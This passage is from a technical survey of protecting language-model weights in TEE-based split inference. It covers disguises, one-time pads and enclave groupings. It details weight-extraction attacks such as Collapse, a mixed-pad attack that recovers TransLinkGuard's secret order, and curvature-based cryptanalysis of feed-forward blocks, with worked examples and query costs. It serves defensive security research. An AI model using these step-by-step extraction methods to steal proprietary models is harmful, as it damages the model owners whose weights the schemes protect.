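Zhou and colleagues attacked the general form (W + S + L)DΠ with a method they call Collapse. They assume that the enclave keeps the sparse mask fixed but regularly changes the low-rank mask, the scaling and the column order. Designers make such changes to stop an attacker from gathering observations under a single key. With these disguises, the changes can help the attacker, because each one provides another disguised version of the same weights.

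The attack first works out which columns in two views hide the same original. Suppose an attacker takes 32 columns from each view, and each view has a mask with two directions. If the two sets hide the same 32 originals, the 64 exposed columns contain only 36 independent directions (32 from the originals and two from each mask), compared with 64 if the sets hide different originals. The attacker can therefore measure how far the two sets overlap by counting independent directions, without the public model.

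Once the columns are aligned, the attacker compares several views to separate the constant weights from the changing masks. The attacker then uses the public model to find the original order, the approximate scale of each column and the likely positions of the altered entries in the sparse mask. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the result on labelled data amounting to at most 1% of the original training set.

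Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on ten combinations of model and task, using one image model and three language models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The averages were:

| Attacker's starting point | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| Disguised weights, used as they are | 40–41% |
| Public model only (black-box baseline) | 62.5% |
| Weights recovered by Collapse | 90–91% |
| Original weights | 91.1% |

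The ranges cover the weight transformations of NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak, as well as the general form. Collapse's results were almost the same for all six, so combining the blocks didn't help.

The top row helps explain why these schemes looked secure. An attacker who starts training from the disguised weights does worse than one who ignores them, because they are a bad starting point. A designer who tests only that attack will conclude that the disguise works. But the low score shows only that the weights are useless while disguised, and Collapse removes the disguise before using them.

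Each result in the table comes from a single training run, and all the tasks are classification. But the recovery itself was close to exact. On BERT-base, Collapse matched every column across views and returned each to its original position, and its estimate of the low-rank mask was 99.97% similar to the real one.

For a fine-tuned model, neither changing the disguise nor keeping it fixed solves the underlying problem. A fixed disguise denies the attacker extra views, but one view is enough for ArrowRevelio when a low-rank mask stands out and for ArrowMatch when there is no such mask.

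### Mixing the columns

A stronger disguise has to combine columns, so that no exposed column is a version of a single original. GroupCover does this by mixing groups of weight vectors. Zhou and colleagues say that this can hide the column structure better, with a different trade-off between security and efficiency. They also suggest, without testing it, that an attacker with the public model may be able to guess which vectors GroupCover mixed, because it chooses its groups by the distances between vectors instead of at random.

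Their own extension of the four blocks uses sparse mixing matrices of the form

M = P₁D₁ + P₂D₂

where P₁ and P₂ are permutations and D₁ and D₂ are scalings. Each column of WM is then a blend of two original columns. The enclave chooses M so that its inverse is sparse too, which keeps the correction cheap. It also mixes the rows by transforming the input. The GPU receives XM₁ and M₁⁻¹(W + L + S)M₂. Multiplying them cancels M₁, and the enclave removes M₂ and the masks from the result.

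Against Collapse, the extended scheme reduced the copies' average accuracy to 62.2%, almost exactly the black-box baseline. Its total running time on one BERT-base block was 903 ms, about the same as ArrowCloak's 923 ms.

The results behind the average vary widely. The copy reached only 0.78 times the baseline's accuracy on the image model, but 1.31 times on one task with the smallest Qwen model. A score below the baseline is weaker evidence for the defence than it appears, because the attacker could have reached the baseline by discarding the disguised weights. Such a score mainly shows that Collapse was the wrong attack to use.

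Zhou and colleagues tested the scheme only against Collapse, without adapting the attack to the new mixing matrices. They acknowledge this and claim no general security. ArrowCloak was in a similar position after it defeated ArrowMatch, but an attack designed for its structure broke it a year later.

### Amulet: keeping the disguise on between layers

Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* (2026) that disguises with security guarantees are slow because they need frequent calls to the enclave, while the fast ones are insecure. Mao, Zhao and colleagues try to avoid this choice in *Amulet* (2025) by keeping the data disguised from one layer to the next. Only the model's input and output pass through the enclave, and inference takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on an unprotected GPU.

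Amulet multiplies the weight matrix on both sides by secret, dense random matrices. The GPU receives a disguised input PXQ₁ and disguised weights Q₁⁻¹WQ₂. Multiplying them gives

(PXQ₁)(Q₁⁻¹WQ₂) = P(XW)Q₂

The result is the true output, still disguised by P and Q₂. The next layer's weights begin with Q₂⁻¹, which cancels Q₂. Dense matrices are practical here because the enclave prepares the disguised weights in advance and never has to correct an intermediate layer's result. Every exposed column then combines all the original columns, which removes the resemblance that ArrowMatch relies on.

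Activation functions are harder because they work on shuffled numbers but not on blended ones. Amulet therefore temporarily turns the blend into a shuffle. To avoid exposing the true values, it also replaces each number with a block of copies, each multiplied by a different secret positive number, and shuffles all the copies together. ReLU works on these copies because multiplying by a positive number before ReLU gives the same result as multiplying after it. The GPU then uses matrices that the enclave prepared to turn each block back into a single number and restore the blend.

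GELU doesn't have this property. For GELU, Amulet sets one of the factors to 1 and later picks out the copies that have it.

Mao and colleagues argue that the GPU's owner learns nothing about the weights, however many inputs the owner chooses, meaning that the mutual information between the weights and everything the owner observes is zero. This would be a much stronger guarantee than resistance to known attacks, because it would hold against unlimited computing power. Mao and colleagues argue separately for the first layer (whose input gets an additional fresh random mask), the activation layers and the later linear layers, then conclude that running the layers in sequence leaks nothing more.

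The central step is that for any disguised matrix and any candidate W, some pair of secret matrices would turn the candidate into the disguised matrix. This shows that every candidate is possible, but zero information requires the observation to be equally likely under every candidate. Amulet draws the entries of its secret matrices uniformly between −1 and 1, which doesn't ensure this. In a layer with a single weight w, the GPU would receive w multiplied by one such number and divided by another. A result of 1,000 is a thousand times likelier if w = 500 than if w = 0.5. The GPU therefore gets some information, though only about the rough size of the weights, which an attacker could probably guess from a public model.

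Activation layers also reveal more than the argument implies. The secret factors for ReLU are positive, so every copy has the same sign as the original number. The owner can learn what share of a layer's pre-activations is positive by counting the positive copies.

Layer normalisation, which transformers use throughout, is a larger gap. By Mao and colleagues' formulas, the GPU computes the true normalised activations, and only their order is secret. None of the three parts of the argument covers this step. In the feed-forward block, the widening layer sits between normalisation and GELU, and GELU's input includes the true pre-activations among the scaled copies. The owner therefore sees true values on both sides of a linear layer, although they are shuffled and, on the output side, mixed with decoys.

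The attack by Li, Wang and colleagues in the previous section recovered weights from shuffled values on both sides of a layer. They did not test it on Amulet, so whether it would work there is unknown. Amulet's decoys and fresh shuffles would make the matching harder. Mao and colleagues measured Amulet's speed, accuracy, preprocessing and storage. For security, they supplemented their proof only with statistics showing that the disguised weights no longer resemble the originals. Those statistics don't rule out an attack, because ArrowCloak's disguised columns also looked almost unrelated to the public ones before Liu and colleagues removed the shared direction.

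## Masking the activations that cross the boundary

Disguises change the weights that the GPU holds. The enclave can also mask the activations it sends out by adding random numbers to them, as Slalom does, so that the GPU never receives a layer's true input. If the enclave draws fresh numbers for each input and never reuses them, they form a one-time pad, which can hide the activations perfectly. But preparing enough pads takes so much work that designers look for shortcuts, and at least one shortcut leaks the secrets it should protect.

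### How the enclave adds and removes a pad

Let a be a row of activations and W the layer's weights, so that the layer computes aW. The enclave adds a random row m and sends a + m to the GPU, which returns

(a + m)W = aW + mW

The enclave then subtracts mW, which it worked out earlier, to get aW.

Suppose a = (3, 1) and the layer has one output, with weights 2 and 5. The true result is 3×2 + 1×5 = 11. The enclave adds the pad (4, −6) to a and sends (7, −5) to the GPU, which returns 7×2 − 5×5 = −11. The pad contributes 4×2 − 6×5 = −22, which the enclave subtracts from −11 to recover 11.

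Additive masking doesn't work for ReLU. If the enclave masks (3, 1) with the pad (4, −6), the GPU receives (7, −5) and returns (7, 0). Subtracting ReLU(4, −6) = (4, 0) leaves (3, 0), but the right answer is (3, 1). No other correction would work, because ReLU can give the same output for different true values. Under the pad −6, for example, the true values 1 and −1 reach the GPU as −5 and −7, and ReLU turns both into 0, although the right answers are 1 and 0. SiLU doesn't erase the difference, but the correction depends on the true value, so the enclave would have to evaluate SiLU itself to find it.

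Activation functions therefore need unmasked values. To keep those values from the owner, the enclave has to remove the pad, apply the function and add a new pad before the next linear layer. Normalisation and softmax need the same treatment. According to *SpliTEE*, TwinShield sends softmax to the GPU, masked by a combination of scaling and shuffling, but that masking has no security proof and is open to algebraic attack.

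### Hiding a number perfectly

In ordinary arithmetic, a padded value can leak information about the true value. If the enclave draws pads between 0 and 100 and the GPU receives 103, the true value must be at least 3.

Arithmetic in a finite field removes this leak. The field contains the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and any result outside that range wraps around. With p = 101 and the pad (60, 99), the activations (3, 1) become (63, 100). The GPU computes 63×2 + 100×5 = 626, which wraps around to 20. The pad contributes 615, which wraps around to 9, and 20 − 9 = 11 as before.

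When the GPU receives 63, the true value could be anything from 0 to 100, because each possibility corresponds to exactly one pad and all 101 pads are equally likely. The GPU's owner therefore learns nothing about the true value from the 63, even with unlimited computing power. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) proves this for lists of any length. In practice, a system like Slalom generates its pads with a cipher, so the pads are only as secure as the cipher.

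Activations and weights are usually fractions, so the system multiplies them by a fixed factor and rounds them to whole numbers. The prime has to be large enough that no true result wraps around. *SpliTEE* reports that this rounding lowers accuracy by up to 0.5% for Slalom's image networks and up to 1.9% for TwinShield's language models.

SpliTEE avoids the rounding by adding noise in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. But a 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven significant digits, so adding very large noise to a small activation loses the activation's last digits, and subtracting the noise later doesn't restore them. SpliTEE therefore limits the noise and provides only a weaker, statistical form of privacy. Even so, the errors in the layer that narrows the feed-forward block were large enough to change the model's output drastically, so SpliTEE runs that layer inside the enclave.

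### What a pad leaves exposed

A pad hides the activations but not the weights, which the GPU's owner can still copy. In SpliTEE this is harmless because the GPU's operator already owns the model. On a customer's device, the designer also has to disguise the weights or send the GPU only weights that are already public, as Li and colleagues do in TEESlice.

Pads address attacks in which the owner records a layer's true inputs and outputs and solves for the weights W. They don't help against attacks such as ArrowMatch, which work on the disguised weights.

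The masks block that route to the weights only if the enclave uses a fresh one for each input. If it reuses a mask for two inputs, the owner can subtract one masked input from the other to get the exact difference between the true inputs, and can recover weights from such differences alone. The preparation step in *MirageNet* generates one global random mask for the inputs and stores precomputed noise for the enclave. A design that applied such a mask unchanged in every inference would have this weakness.

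### The cost of fresh pads

Computing mW takes exactly as much arithmetic as computing aW, so an enclave that draws the pad m only when it needs it must do the whole layer's work itself and hold a copy of W. It can't offload mW to the GPU, because that would reveal m.

Saini, Jiang and Liu measured this overhead in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. In LLaMA-3 8B, a language model from Meta, the narrowing layer of each feed-forward block takes up 224 MB as 32-bit integers, while enclaves on consumer machines often have 128 MB or less. The multiplication alone took more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds per token across the model's 32 layers.

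The enclave can instead prepare pads in advance and use each one once. For a layer with 11,008 inputs and 4,096 outputs, at 4 bytes per number, m and mW together take about 60 KB per token. Thirty-two such layers need 1.9 MB per token, so a 128 MB enclave holding nothing else would run out of pads after fewer than 70 tokens.

To reduce storage, the enclave could regenerate each m from a short secret seed and store only mW, which would cut the total to about 0.5 MB per token. It could also encrypt the stored values and keep them in ordinary memory. But neither measure reduces the number of multiplications. At 70 milliseconds per layer, preparing pads for 1,000 tokens of LLaMA-3 8B would take about 37 minutes, even counting only one linear layer in each block.

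Mao and colleagues' Amulet needs far fewer pads because it masks only the model's input. The enclave prepares the pad and its correction before the input arrives. After the first layer, Amulet relies on its disguise instead of pads.

Another option is to build new pads from a few old ones. The enclave stores K random rows n₁, …, n_K, along with the products n₁W, …, n_KW. For each token, it draws random coefficients and mixes the rows:

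m = α₁n₁ + … + α_Kn_K

Applying the same coefficients to the stored products gives mW, so the enclave never has to multiply by W again. With K = 10, this takes 0.7 MB and 0.23 milliseconds per layer for LLaMA-3 8B. In Saini and colleagues' tests with a 128-token prompt, the first token of the answer appeared after 3.6 seconds, compared with 187 seconds when the enclave computed every mW from scratch.

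### TransLinkGuard's pad

In Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, the pad has a different job. TransLinkGuard shuffles the rows of a weight matrix into a secret order, so the layer works only if the enclave shuffles the input entries to match. The GPU runs the activation function in the feed-forward block and passes the true activations a to the enclave. If the enclave simply shuffled them and sent them back, the owner could compare the two lists and read off the order. The enclave therefore adds a pad before shuffling:

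1. The enclave sends (a + m)Π, where Π is the secret reordering.
2. The GPU multiplies this by the shuffled weights ΠᵀW. The two reorderings cancel, leaving aW + mW.
3. The enclave subtracts mW and shuffles the result into the order that the next block expects.

The owner sees a anyway, so the pad protects only the secret order. Li, Xie and colleagues point out that a list of d entries has d! possible orders, far too many to guess.

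In tests of TransLinkGuard on 20 combinations of model and task, the stolen copies averaged 1.01 times the black-box baseline's accuracy, and the enclave did less than 0.1% of the model's arithmetic. That share excludes computing mW, which Li, Xie and colleagues assign to the model provider or to the enclave in an offline phase. For LLaMA2-7B, they report an enclave share of 0.0115%, but computing mW with a fresh pad for every token would add work equal to about 22% of the model's arithmetic.

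Saini and colleagues argue that generating fresh pads takes so many resources that the enclave in a practical version would have to build them from a small stored set. They attacked a simulated version that does this, although the original proposal doesn't specify it.

### Recovering the secret order from mixed pads

Every mixed pad lies in the K-dimensional space spanned by the stored rows, whatever coefficients the enclave chooses. A pad for LLaMA-3 8B has 14,336 entries, but with K = 10 it can vary in only ten directions. The owner can learn those directions and remove them.

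In a simplified example with a list of three entries, a single stored row and no wrap-around, every pad after shuffling is a multiple of one fixed list. The owner sends the enclave zeros in place of the activations, and the enclave returns the pad alone, say (3, 2, 1). The owner then sends (1, 0, 0) and receives (6, 5, 2), which must be a multiple of (3, 2, 1) with 1 added to one entry. Subtracting 1 from the second entry leaves (6, 4, 2), which is twice the pad, while subtracting it from the first or third doesn't leave a multiple. The enclave therefore moves the first entry to second place.

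The full attack works the same way:

1. The owner sends zeros slightly more than K times and works out the space that contains the pads.
2. The owner builds a filter that removes everything in that space.
3. For each input position, the owner sends a list with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere. The filtered reply shows where the 1 went.

The attack requires that the owner can replace the tensors that go into the enclave and that the secret order stays fixed throughout. The order is fixed in TransLinkGuard, which Zhou and colleagues classify as a static scheme. Unlike most of the attacks on disguised weights, this one doesn't require the owner to have a public version of the model.

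Saini and colleagues ran the attack on a single processor thread with K = 10:

| Model | Queries per layer | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

At this rate, the 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours. Each layer has a second, shorter secret order that the owner recovers by the same method. The finished copy scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer needed the enclave.

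The simulation doesn't weaken this result much, because the attack relies on the algebra of the pads rather than the hardware. However, the result applies only to versions of TransLinkGuard that mix stored pads.

Soter's integrity checks, which also mix a small stored set, fail for the same reason, as do TSQP's. An owner can find the space of test inputs by recording two batches of traffic and identifying the directions they share.

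### Countermeasures and their price

Saini and colleagues tried two simple fixes. The first had the enclave mix a random subset of the stored rows each time. The owner needed more samples but still always succeeded, because the pads came from the same space. The second had the enclave store more rows, but the attack time grew only in proportion to the number of rows, K. An owner who doesn't know K can find it by collecting pads until every new one is a linear combination of those already collected.

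Memory also limits K. A 128 MB enclave can hold at most 56 rows per layer of LLaMA-3 8B, even if it stores nothing else. To cover every direction, it would need 14,336 rows. Those rows and their products would take 4.5 times as much memory as W, and mixing them would take 4.5 times as many multiplications as computing mW directly. The shortcut therefore saves work only when K is too small to be secure.

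The enclave could watch for suspicious traffic, such as repeated zeros, and slow down or end the session. Saini and colleagues note that this would make the attack harder without fixing the flaw. An owner could probably evade a check for zeros by sending the same ordinary activations several times and subtracting the replies. The activations cancel, leaving only differences between pads, which lie in the same space as the pads.

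A trusted server could send the enclave fresh pads and their precomputed products. This would stop the attack, but the device would depend on a network connection, which defeats much of the purpose of running the model locally. Even if the enclave generated each m from a shared seed, the server would still have to send about 0.5 MB per token for LLaMA-3 8B. It would also have to do the narrowing layer's full multiplication for every token. Saini and colleagues leave finding a fast way to use fresh pads as an open problem that may need new cryptography or hardware.

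### True values on both sides of the pad

Fresh pads might not be enough to protect TransLinkGuard. In the LLaMA version that Saini and colleagues describe, the owner sees the true activations that enter the enclave before the narrowing layer. After that layer, the enclave removes the pad, adds the residual connection and returns the result in the next block's secret order. The owner also sees the residual values, in the previous block's order.

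Each entry of the result is therefore a fixed weighted sum of numbers the owner can record. For LLaMA-3 8B, that sum has 14,336 + 4,096 = 18,432 unknown weights, so about that many suitable tokens should be enough to solve for them. The pad has no effect on these equations because the enclave has already removed it. The solution would give the narrowing layer's weights in the next block's order, which is all a working copy needs.

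Li, Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who tries to bypass the enclave in this way. Their attacker used a small dataset to train a replacement for the narrowing layer and the normalisation after it, and the copies did only slightly better than the black-box baseline. They argued that the layer has too many parameters to imitate. This is a reasonable argument against training on a few examples, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who solves linear equations from recorded activations.

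SLIP can have a similar problem. It splits important weight matrices between a trusted side, which may be a cloud server instead of an enclave, and an untrusted device. It first breaks each matrix W into a sum of simpler matrices, ordered by magnitude. The trusted side keeps the few largest and computes their contribution, while the device holds the rest, W_D, and receives only padded activations. The trusted side then removes the effect of each pad r from the device's result with a stored "cancellation mask", rW_D. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that preparing these masks takes a lot of computation and requires the trusted side to keep the original matrices.

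*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) proves that the padded activations look like uniformly random numbers to the device. But the proof that the model is safe also assumes that W_D doesn't really help a thief, which Refael and colleagues offer as a hypothesis and support with experiments. Removing fewer than ten patterns from certain layers in a single block raised a model's perplexity from about 10 to several thousand. This shows that the exposed weights are useless as they are, but so were the disguised weights that Collapse recovered. W_D is in effect W with a low-rank mask, so a thief who has a closely related public model could try to use it to fill in the missing patterns.

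In Refael and colleagues' protocol for a simple multilayer network, the device runs every unsplit layer in full. If a split layer sits between two unsplit ones, the device supplies that layer's true input and receives its true output after the activation function. With ReLU, the device's owner can then use the positive outputs to solve for the layer's weights, no matter how good the pads are. Splitting consecutive layers avoids this because the device sees the values between them only after they are masked with pads.

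## Which groupings inside the enclave resist recovery

Disguises and pads protect linear layers that run on the GPU. A designer can also move linear layers into the enclave beside their activation functions, so the values passed between them never leave it. A grouping is a run of consecutive layers that the enclave executes. Small groupings give little protection, and attacks from 2026 recover much of a transformer's feed-forward block. The known attacks do not extend to groupings of several transformer blocks.

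If a grouping's input and output cross the enclave boundary as plain numbers, the device's owner can see the raw outputs of a small network. Cryptanalytic extraction, a branch of research that computes weights from chosen inputs and their outputs, assumes the same kind of access. Online services rarely provide it, since they seldom return raw outputs and never return those of an inner layer. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) names split inference as a setting where an attacker might have such access.

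### One linear layer and its activation function

If the enclave holds only a linear layer, the owner can recover it by solving the linear system described earlier, which needs d + 1 suitable input vectors for a layer with d inputs. Putting the activation function in the enclave too hides the pre-activations, but the owner can usually work them out.

The sigmoid and tanh activation functions map each pre-activation to a different output within a fixed range, so the owner can invert them. For the sigmoid, a = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) gives z = ln(a/(1 − a)). Rounding interferes with this only near the ends of the range. For example, a pre-activation of 10 gives 0.99995, which rounds to 1 in 16-bit floating point, but the owner can avoid this by choosing smaller inputs.

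With ReLU, the owner needs d + 1 positive readings for each neuron (one output of the linear layer with its activation function), and the inputs can differ from neuron to neuron. In the earlier example, W = [[2, −1], [0.5, 3]] and b = (1, −2), and these inputs are enough:

| Neuron | Inputs | Outputs after ReLU | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) | 1, 3, 2 | Weights 2 and −1, constant 1 |
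| Second | (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 1) | 1, 4, 1.5 | Weights 0.5 and 3, constant −2 |

The second neuron's second weight is 4 − 1 = 3, its first weight is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and its constant is 1 − 3 = −2. If the layer's inputs come from another ReLU, the entry −1 never occurs naturally, but an owner who only watches can use the input (1, 1) instead, where the first neuron outputs 2. When a neuron is positive for about half of the inputs, the owner needs roughly twice as many inputs as for the linear layer alone.

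Other weight-free steps remove a little more information. Softmax gives the same result if every score rises by the same amount, so its output doesn't reveal that amount. The logarithm of the ratio of two softmax outputs still equals the difference between their scores. If softmax follows the layer in the example, the input (0, 0) gives probabilities of 0.953 and 0.047, and ln(0.953/0.047) is 3, the difference between the constants 1 and −2. Two more inputs give the differences between the weights, 1.5 and −4. The owner can't recover the individual weights, but any layer with those differences produces the same probabilities for every input.

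Normalisation hides the size of each row but preserves the proportions between its entries. Each run therefore gives an attacker one fewer equation, and the layer's overall scale stays unknown. This hardly matters to someone stealing the model, because the normalisation removes that scale anyway. LayerNorm, like softmax, also hides any constant added to every entry in a row.

Max-pooling discards more information, since if each window holds four values, the owner sees only the largest and doesn't learn the other three or which position it came from. But the output still changes linearly with the input as long as the largest value stays in the same position. The owner can look for inputs where that position changes, much as the attack on ReLU networks looks for inputs where a neuron switches on.

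### Two linear layers with a ReLU between them

With a second linear layer in the enclave, the owner no longer sees the output of the first layer or the input of the second, so the linear system doesn't apply directly. But a ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the bends where the pieces meet reveal its weights.

Suppose that the layer in the example feeds a second linear layer with one output, whose weights are 4 and −1:

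y = 4 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − ReLU(0.5x₁ + 3x₂ − 2)

The owner holds x₂ at 0 and increases x₁. The output bends at x₁ = −0.5, where the first neuron switches on, and at x₁ = 4, where the second does. These are critical points, meaning inputs at which some neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero. Near each one, the owner measures how y responds to small changes in both inputs:

| Position (with x₂ = 0) | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ |
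|---|---|---|
| x₁ below −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ between −0.5 and 4 | 8 | −4 |
| x₁ above 4 | 7.5 | −7 |

At each bend, the slopes change by the neuron's incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight. The change is (8, −4) = 4 × (2, −1) at the first bend and (−0.5, −3) = −1 × (0.5, 3) at the second. The position of the bend then gives the constant b. The first neuron's pre-activation is zero at (−0.5, 0), so 2 × (−0.5) + b = 0 and b = 1.

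The owner can't tell whether the first neuron has incoming weights (2, −1) and outgoing weight 4, or incoming weights (1, −0.5) and outgoing weight 8. Both versions compute the same function when the constant is scaled to match, so either works for a copy.

The sign matters more. A neuron with weights (0.5, 3) that switches on at a bend changes the slopes in the same way as one with weights (−0.5, −3) that switches off there. In this example, the slopes at the far left are zero, so both neurons must be off there. Working out the signs is harder with many neurons. Once the owner has the first layer, they can compute the inputs to the second layer and solve the linear system for the second layer's weights.

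Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov turned this idea into a precise attack in 2020. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack was 2²⁰ (about a million) times as accurate as an earlier one and used a hundredth of the queries. But its search for the signs could take exponential time. In 2023, Isaac Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a polynomial-time method and extracted a network with 1.2 million parameters (Shi and Fu, 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*).

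Those attacks measured one output at a time. A grouping in an enclave usually returns a list of outputs, and every output that depends on a neuron changes slope at the same critical point. Abad and colleagues arrange these slope changes in a matrix with one row per output. Every row is a multiple of the neuron's incoming weights. When the grouping has only one hidden layer, every column is a multiple of the neuron's outgoing weights. Combining the rows gives a better estimate of the incoming weights because the rounding errors partly cancel.

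Abad and colleagues tested this on networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons. Measuring the slopes on one side of a bend takes 785 queries, one at a starting point and one for a nudge to each input. Measuring both sides therefore takes 1,570 queries per neuron, compared with about 6,200 for the older single-output method. Neither count includes the queries needed to find the bend.

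The results depend heavily on numerical precision. Error is measured as the largest error in any weight or constant of a neuron whose weights have been scaled to length 1. The errors below are medians for networks trained to recognise handwritten digits.

| Arithmetic | Usable bends | Error with one output | Error with all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 99% | 0.0000000001 | 0.0000000001 |
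| 32-bit | 97% | 0.0041 | 0.0008 |
| 16-bit | 1.1% | 0.22 | 0.22 |

At 16 bits, the attack found few usable bends and estimated the weights badly even at those. Longer steps reduced the effect of rounding at 64 bits, as expected, but made the estimates worse at 32 bits because about half of them crossed another bend that the attack failed to detect. Running an enclosed ReLU grouping at 16 bits therefore adds some protection. However, the tests used such small networks that they provide little evidence of how much better an attacker could do with more queries or a different method.

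### Feed-forward blocks with smooth activations

A transformer's feed-forward block has the same structure, but GELU and SiLU have no sharp bends, so there are no critical points to find. Hasan and Vassilev instead measure curvature, which is how the slopes change as the input changes.

For each output, the curvature is a d × d matrix of the form

H = Σⱼ vⱼ · φ″(zⱼ) · wⱼwⱼᵀ

Here wⱼ holds the incoming weights of hidden neuron j, vⱼ is its outgoing weight to that output, zⱼ is its pre-activation and φ″ is the second derivative of the activation function. The matrix wⱼwⱼᵀ contains the products of every pair of incoming weights. Different outputs have different vⱼ, so their curvature matrices are different weighted sums of the same matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ.

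A single mixture can be decomposed in many ways, but several mixtures of the same ingredients can leave only one possible decomposition. Hasan and Vassilev show by counting unknowns that at least five mixtures are necessary for a block with 64 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. In one set of tests, four mixtures yielded none of the true directions with a cosine similarity above 0.90, eight yielded some, and 16 yielded most.

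Measuring the curvature around one point takes 2d² + 1 queries, or 8,193 for d = 64. Every query returns all the outputs, so the owner can form all 16 mixtures from the same measurements.

The target models were small image transformers with about 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. In the final block, the attack recovered 86.7% of neuron directions for GELU and 91.1% for SiLU, with a similarity of at least 0.90. It also worked on the other three blocks of the one GELU model in which every block was tested.

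Curvature doesn't give the lengths of the incoming weights, the constants or the second layer. Hasan and Vassilev fitted these to 12,000 recorded pairs of natural inputs and outputs, keeping the recovered directions fixed. They put the copied block into the original model and compared the two versions on test images. With GELU, the modified model gave the same answer as the original on 92.8% of images, and its accuracy was 1.24 percentage points lower. With SiLU, it gave the same answer on 95.0%, and its accuracy was 0.57 points lower.

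This matches a design that encloses one feed-forward block and exposes the rest of the model. The result is still an imperfect copy of one block in a very small model. Hasan and Vassilev report no comparison with a block trained from scratch on the same 12,000 pairs, so it is unclear how much the recovered directions improve the copy.

Rounding the outputs to four decimal places reduced the attack's average similarity to 0.33, but making the steps 30 times as long brought it back to 0.92. Adding random noise of a similar size also failed against longer steps. A longer step changes the output more, so the rounding error matters less, and smooth functions have no kinks for the step to cross.

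For the 768 inputs of GPT-2, one set of curvature measurements would take about 1.18 million queries. An owner who can inject activations could send 1,024 queries per full-length pass, one per token, and finish in about 1,150 passes. The decomposition might fail at that size because its numerical search can get stuck. Hasan and Vassilev didn't test it on that many inputs.

### Gated feed-forward blocks

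Many current language models use a gated feed-forward block with three weight matrices:

y = W_o(σ(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x))

A gated block sends its input through two linear layers, applies the activation function to the first result (the gate), and multiplies the two results entry by entry. Another linear layer then produces the output. Hasan and Vassilev leave this design to future work because its curvature mixes the weights of the first two layers. Shi and Fu attack it for blocks without bias terms, as in the models they tested.

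They start with curvature, which gives candidates for the direction of each neuron's gate weights but not for their length or sign. They then query the block in pairs, at x and −x. SiLU and GELU both satisfy σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, which separates the remaining unknowns:

- **Lengths and the other two matrices.** Half the difference between the two outputs stays the same if a neuron's gate weights change sign. The attacker can therefore fit these quantities without knowing the signs. If c is the length of the gate weights and C is the neuron's contribution from the other two matrices, small inputs reveal c²C and large inputs reveal cC. Dividing one by the other gives c.
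- **Signs.** Half the sum of the two outputs depends linearly on the signs, so the attacker can find them all by solving linear equations.

This attack takes far more queries than the attack on ungated blocks. It used about 9.9 million queries to recover the part of a Qwen block that acts on 192 of its 1,024 inputs, and 28.5 million to extend this to every input for three of the six layers tested. Errors in the table are relative to the size of the true output.

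| Model | Part of the block recovered | Arithmetic in the target | Median output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers | All 1,024 inputs, 128 outputs | 64-bit | Under 0.001% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one layer | 256 inputs, 128 outputs | 64-bit | 0.20% |
| Gemma-3-1B, one layer | All 1,152 inputs and outputs | 64-bit | 0.49% |
| T5-v1.1-small, one layer | 192 inputs, 512 outputs | 32-bit | 0.31% |
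| Kshana-170M, one layer | 192 inputs, 576 outputs | 16-bit (FP16) | 0.87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one layer | 192 inputs, 512 outputs | 16-bit (BF16) | 4.6% |

The 64-bit results show that the mathematics works on blocks from real language models. In the Qwen tests that covered every input, 84% to 97% of the recovered weights were within one rounding step of the stored values. The last row is closer to practice, though, because language models usually run at 16 bits. In that row, only 2.2% of the recovered weights were exact, and the attack missed at least one neuron's gate direction almost completely. The rows also differ in model and size, so they don't isolate the effect of precision.

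Shi and Fu tested the copied blocks on random inputs and did not put them back into a language model, so it is unclear how much a 4.6% error would harm the model's answers, or whether a little training would repair it.

Shi and Fu stress that this is not an attack on an online service, because nobody has shown how to work out one block's outputs from a model's final answers. But if an enclave holds one feed-forward block, and the block's input and output cross the boundary in plain form, an attacker can read those outputs directly. Shi and Fu estimate that 9.9 to 28.5 million separate calls would take between 27 hours and 33 days at 10 to 100 milliseconds each. On a device, sending many token rows together could shorten this considerably.

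### Attention

An attention grouping would keep the query, key, value and output projections together with the softmax. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified version of this grouping with one attention head is easy to recover. A head is one set of query, key and value projections, and real models run many heads in parallel.

Their version returns one number for the last token in a sequence. It has a d × d matrix W, which combines the query and key weights, and a list v, which combines the value and output weights. The attack uses very short sequences:

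1. With a single token x, softmax has only one score and gives it a share of 1. The output is x · v, so d queries reveal v.
2. With two tokens, softmax reduces to a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. The owner knows v, so the output reveals the first token's share. Inverting the sigmoid gives a linear equation in the entries of W.

Suppose v = (3, 1) and the owner wants the entry in the first row and second column of W, which is 2. The owner sends the tokens (1, 1) and (0, 1), whose scores differ by that entry. The first token's share is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881, and the output is 1 + 0.881 × 3 = 3.642. The owner reverses these steps to get 0.881 and then 2.

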